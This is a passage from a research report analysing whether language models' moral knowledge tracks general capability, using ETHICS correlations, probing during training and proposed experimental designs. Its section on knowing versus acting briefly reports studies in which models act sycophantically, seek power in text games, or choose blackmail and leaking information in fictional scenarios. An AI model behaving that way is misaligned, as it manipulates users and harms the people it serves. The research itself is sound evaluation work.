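The chat models' scores range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The score accounts for 70.8 percent of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models.

Newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 percent for recent frontier models. These results support the idea of a general axis, but they come from general benchmarks, not moral ones.

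Ren and colleagues compared a safety benchmark with this axis by ranking the models on both and calculating Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They did the same with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens where developers hadn't published it.

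### ETHICS as one more general benchmark

Among chat models, ETHICS scores correlate at 0.822 with the capabilities score and at 0.816 with training compute. The general benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average. Moral knowledge therefore at first appears more closely tied to general ability than the parts of general ability are to each other.

That comparison is uneven, because a score that combines 12 benchmarks contains less noise than any one of them, so almost any test correlates better with the combination. Suppose an extra benchmark has a correlation of r with each of k others, which also have a correlation of r with one another. Its correlation with their combined score is

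r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.675 and k = 12, the formula gives 0.81. It assumes equal weights and Pearson rather than rank correlations, but it is close enough to show that 0.822 is about the correlation expected of a typical thirteenth benchmark. This isn't surprising, since answering an ETHICS question requires a model to read a short scenario, know how everyday life works and answer in the right form.

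With 26 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.92. This interval is too narrow, because eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and so are not independent.

### The weaker link in base models

For a report on pretraining, base models matter more, and Ren and colleagues give separate figures for them in an appendix. The last two rows are general benchmarks that aren't part of the capabilities score:

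| Test | Correlation, base models | Correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, all tasks | 0.703 | 0.822 |
| Commonsense | 0.596 | 0.693 |
| Duties | 0.459 | 0.388 |
| Justice | 0.682 | 0.509 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.566 | 0.750 |
| Virtue | 0.559 | 0.735 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.804 | 0.777 |
| QuALITY (long reading passages) | 0.905 | 0.888 |

Scores on general benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another in base models than in chat models. The same formula, with r estimated from the 78.3 percent figure, predicts about 0.86 for an ordinary extra benchmark. ETHICS is well below that and below all 12 benchmarks in the capabilities score, the lowest of which is 0.728, though being part of the score raises the values for those 12.

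This could mean that moral knowledge is partly independent of general language competence before post-training. A more mundane explanation is that plain prompts measure base models badly. For example, Alizadeh and colleagues' label search sharply raised base models' ETHICS scores. If some base models can handle the answer format and others can't, the ranking partly reflects format. The sample is also small, and the interval around 0.703 runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. Running the label search on all 27 base models and correlating those scores with the capabilities score would help decide between the two explanations.

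The individual tasks correlate less well than the overall score, as expected of shorter, noisier tests. The correlation for Commonsense, the task closest to moral norm knowledge as defined here, is in the middle of the range.

### What the correlation leaves open

About a third of the variance in the chat models' ETHICS ranks is not shared with their capabilities ranks (0.822 squared is 0.68). For base models, the unshared portion is half. Some of this unshared variance is measurement noise, and some may come from differences in post-training or from test items that leaked into the training text, so it doesn't measure how much moral knowledge is independent of general ability.

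The shared part is ambiguous too, because a common cause would produce it. Training with more compute produces a model that knows more about chemistry, French and manners, even if learning about one doesn't help it learn about the others. The 0.816 correlation with compute fits this explanation and the idea that moral knowledge depends on general competence equally well.

Comparing only models trained with equal compute would help, and there is a formula that approximates this. If x is the correlation between capabilities and compute, the correlation between ETHICS and capabilities with compute held constant is

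(0.822 − 0.816x) / √[(1 − 0.816²)(1 − x²)]

A correlation of 0.822 would shrink to 0.49 if x were 0.8, and to 0.35 if x were 0.9.

Comparing finished models also does not show when they learned moral distinctions. The correlation could still be 0.822 if every model learned the basic distinctions in the first 2 percent of pretraining and the remaining differences came from how well each one handled long or subtle scenarios.

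In *MoReBench*, moral reasoning scores correlate only weakly (−0.245 to 0.216) with four general measures: user preference, broad expert questions, competition math and coding. This appears to contradict the ETHICS result, but *MoReBench* compares only 14 models, all strong reasoning models, whereas Ren and colleagues' chat models start at half a billion parameters. A narrow range of ability lowers any correlation with ability. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.216 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7.

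*MoReBench* also grades written reasoning rather than knowledge. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) responds to such sceptical results by arguing that models have substantial moral knowledge and that even some smaller ones reason well when researchers elicit the reasoning better.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also reports a null result. It places the moral explanations of 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from avoiding punishment to following general principles, and finds that eight measures of the responses, such as length and syntactic complexity, don't significantly predict a model's stage. However, a regression with eight predictors and 13 models has only four degrees of freedom left, so it had little power to detect a relationship. Length and syntactic complexity are also poor measures of general language competence.

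### Knowing, endorsing and acting

Unlike on ETHICS, more capable chat models tend to score worse on measures of conduct. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.499 between capability and good behavior on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which a player can harm others or seek power. The correlation between capability and avoiding sycophancy, here the habit of repeating back the answer a user prefers, was −0.668.

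MACHIAVELLI scores differ little between models, so that ranking depends on small gaps. The sycophancy result is firmer, and post-training can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation is −0.656 in base models. The correlation may arise because models that predict text well can also work out what a person with the described opinions would like to hear. If so, the same growing competence that raises ETHICS scores also makes sycophancy worse.

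Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish tests of ethical knowledge, where scores correlate with capability, from tests of propensity, where they may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation for each benchmark.

More recent results support the contrast but not the negative correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one task, R-Judge, a model reads a record of an AI agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The paper measured conduct by how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, this rate had a correlation of −0.44 with a combination of MMLU and GPQA. With 19 more models added, the correlation was only −0.16,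 and among those 19 alone it was 0.07.

Recognizing a dangerous action is not quite the same as knowing a moral norm, but the pattern matches Ren and colleagues' findings. In both, recognition improves with general knowledge, while conduct neither reliably improves nor reliably worsens with it. Correlations from a small group of models can also be misleading. In this study, the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU in the first nine models, but only 0.16 in 20 models.

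The values a model endorses can differ from the moral norms it knows. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a questionnaire on moral foundations. For almost all developers, larger and more capable models gave answers further from the human average. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty. This doesn't show that they know less about human norms, because a model could predict people's answers perfectly and still give different ones when asked for its own.

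### The RoBERTa baseline

For the order in which models learn different things, the classic comparison is Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*. They retrained RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that learns by filling in hidden words, and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. Then they tested each checkpoint for grammar, facts, commonsense and reasoning, and recorded how much of the training it took to get 97 percent of the way to the best result:

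| Test | Share of training needed |
|---|---|
| Linear probes for parts of speech, sentence structure and similar | 20% |
| Preferring a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one | 36% |
| Filling in facts, and choosing the sentence that makes sense | Over half, in most cases |
| Reasoning, such as comparing the sizes of objects | Largely unlearned |

The grammatical sentence test and the tests of facts both use only the model's own probabilities, yet scores on the grammatical sentence test level off sooner. The difference in speed therefore isn't just due to training a probe for some abilities and not for others.

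The results of Liu, Wang and colleagues give a rough scale for when models acquire moral knowledge, although the study did not test it. RoBERTa went through its 46-billion-token corpus almost three times, so 20 percent of training is about 25 billion tokens. In OLMo-2 1B, transfer accuracy on moral context levels off after about 19 billion tokens. In timing, moral context in OLMo-2 therefore looks more like grammar in RoBERTa than like facts or commonsense. The comparison is loose, because OLMo-2 is eight times larger and RoBERTa predicts only the hidden words.

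They also trained three new models, one on Wikipedia, one on news and one on stories, using 12 gigabytes of text for each. All three acquired linguistic knowledge first, but their final scores differed, most of all on factual knowledge. The factual tests came partly from Wikipedia, which gave the Wikipedia model an advantage. More surprisingly, the model trained on stories did worst on most of the commonsense tests, though researchers often use stories to study commonsense.

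Tripling the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference to final scores. A 36-gigabyte mixture of all three sources led to faster learning and better results on every kind of test. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training text may matter more than its quantity.

Running the same experiment on moral knowledge would test the general competence hypothesis. If moral scores depended heavily on the type of text, as factual scores do, while grammar scores stayed the same, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. The result for stories is also a reason not to assume that fiction is the best source of moral knowledge.

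### Why grammar came after moral context

In OLMo-2 1B, grammar crossed the 0.70 threshold a thousand steps after moral context, probably because of how Reblitz-Richardson built and scored the tests. If the order instead reflected the model's actual abilities, the model could tell a kind lie from a cruel one before it could tell a sentence from a jumble of words. That would be a serious problem for the general competence hypothesis.

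One cause is the difference between the grammar and moral sentences. The grammar set includes misplaced words, wrong agreement and misplaced auxiliary verbs. These errors have little in common, but a linear probe has to find one direction that separates all of them from correct sentences. In the moral set, one version usually contains a more pleasant word than the other, which gives the probe a consistent cue.

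Averaging the activations over all tokens also puts the grammar probe at a disadvantage. "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report" contain the same words, so the averages of their initial word vectors are identical. A probe can separate them only after the model has combined the words, and only to the extent that the difference survives averaging. Replacing "protect" with "humiliate", by contrast, changes even the average of the initial word vectors. The onset is also based on the mean over all 16 layers, so early layers, where the model hasn't combined the words much, lower the grammar score further.

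The accuracy curves for moral context and grammar both level off at about 0.77, not far above the 0.70 threshold that marks onset. Both curves are rising slowly by that point, so a small change in accuracy shifts the onset by thousands of steps. With two of the four random seeds, the onset for moral context came after the onset for grammar.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared ceiling may come from the probes rather than the model, and proposes repeating the test on larger models.

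In OLMo-2, sentiment crosses the threshold well before grammar, but RoBERTa shows the opposite order. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa's checkpoints further on standard tasks, performance at judging whether sentences are grammatical reached 97 percent of its best after 16 percent of pretraining, while judging the sentiment of film reviews took 32 percent. The models and methods differ too much to say which order is right, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat either as a fact about how language models learn.

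A larger study confirms that the order in which models appear to learn tasks depends on the threshold for counting a task as learned. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked performance on 91 simple tasks, such as copying, translation and arithmetic, over the first trillion tokens of training in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order was similar across models when the threshold was a fixed accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but the agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score.

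They prefer fixed thresholds, because a weak model can reach most of its own low maximum without being able to do the task. That is sensible for comparing one task across several models, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing two different tests within one model. Their checkpoints are also about 20 billion tokens apart, so the entire rise in moral context in OLMo-2 1B would fit between the first two.

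### Comparing models at equal loss

A better test would compare models that predict text equally well but differ in size. The Pythia models are suitable because they share their training data and tokenizer:

1. Measure the loss of every checkpoint on the same unseen text.
2. Choose several levels of loss and, for each size, find the checkpoint closest to each level.
3. Test these checkpoints on moral pairs and on non-moral pairs of similar difficulty.
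4. Compare the sizes at each level of loss.

If moral knowledge is simply part of general competence, models of different sizes should have similar moral scores when they have the same loss, even though they reached that loss after training on different amounts of text.

Results on general tasks make this plausible. Du and colleagues checked their finding on the published training curves of LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and most points fell on the same line. However, during the first 10 percent of its training, the 65B model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing of the published curves may be responsible. Early training is the period that matters for moral distinctions, so this exception would need checking.

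*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Performance also depended on the training algorithm and on how long training continued after the loss had stopped improving.

Rejecting the general competence hypothesis would require the larger model's advantage at equal loss to be clearly bigger on the moral pairs than on the non-moral ones. If the advantage were similar on both, the larger model might be better at everything.

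### Removing general ability statistically

With many finished models, researchers can instead subtract the part of each score that general ability predicts. Wang and colleagues do this for agent safety. They rank the models on two safety tests and on general knowledge, use the knowledge ranks to predict each set of safety ranks, and correlate what is left over. After this adjustment, accuracy at recognizing unsafe records was almost uncorrelated with avoiding blackmail and leaks (0.04). But two tests of refusing harmful requests, one using agent tasks and the other jailbreak prompts, still correlated at 0.72.

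The equivalent for moral knowledge would be to adjust scores on ETHICS and a second, quite different moral test for the capabilities score, then check whether the residuals correlate. A positive correlation would mean that the two tests share something beyond general ability. If there were no correlation, the unexplained third of the variance in ETHICS ranks would probably be noise or quirks of the benchmark.

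Two tests might share something other than moral knowledge even after their scores are adjusted for general ability. Tests with the same answer format would both depend on the ability to handle it, and Wang and colleagues note that their own two tests overlap because both measure compliance with harmful requests. An incomplete measure of general ability causes a similar problem. MMLU and GPQA, for example, don't cover planning or tool use, so the adjustment leaves any influence of those skills in the scores.

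The method would also work on the checkpoints of a single run, but nearly every ability improves over training, so even two unrelated curves would be highly correlated. Researchers would have to compare changes between neighboring checkpoints, or test whether non-moral curves predict the moral one. Liu, Sun and colleagues have a method for the second approach. They predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task will develop from its accuracy on other tasks with similar internal representations, and explain 68 to 84 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Researchers could use it on a moral task to test whether the non-moral curves fully predict the moral one.

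### Matched non-moral sentences

All of these designs depend on good non-moral comparisons. Reblitz-Richardson's sentiment and grammar pairs are useful, but they differ from the moral context pairs in vocabulary, sentence structure and the information a probe must combine. A matched set would have the same form and dependence on context as the moral pairs, but would call for a practical judgment instead of a moral one.

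An invented example pairs "She put the milk in the fridge to keep it cold" with the same sentence ending in "warm". Another pair would put soup on the stove, making "warm" the sensible ending and "cold" the odd one. Because each word is right in one pair and wrong in the other, counting words gives no advantage. The moral pairs would need the same balance. For example, helping someone "escape" is better if they are a hostage and worse if they are a kidnapper.

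Both sets should also have similar sentence lengths, word frequencies and positions for the changed word. Ideally, people would find the two sets equally easy. A probe could then learn each distinction from the same number of sentences at every checkpoint.

If the two curves rose together across several training runs and model sizes, the simplest explanation would be that the model learned moral judgments of this kind as part of learning to combine words with their context. If the moral curve consistently lagged, that would suggest that learning moral norms requires something more. If the moral curve rose first, the result would be harder to interpret, because moral sentences usually carry more emotion than sentences about milk.
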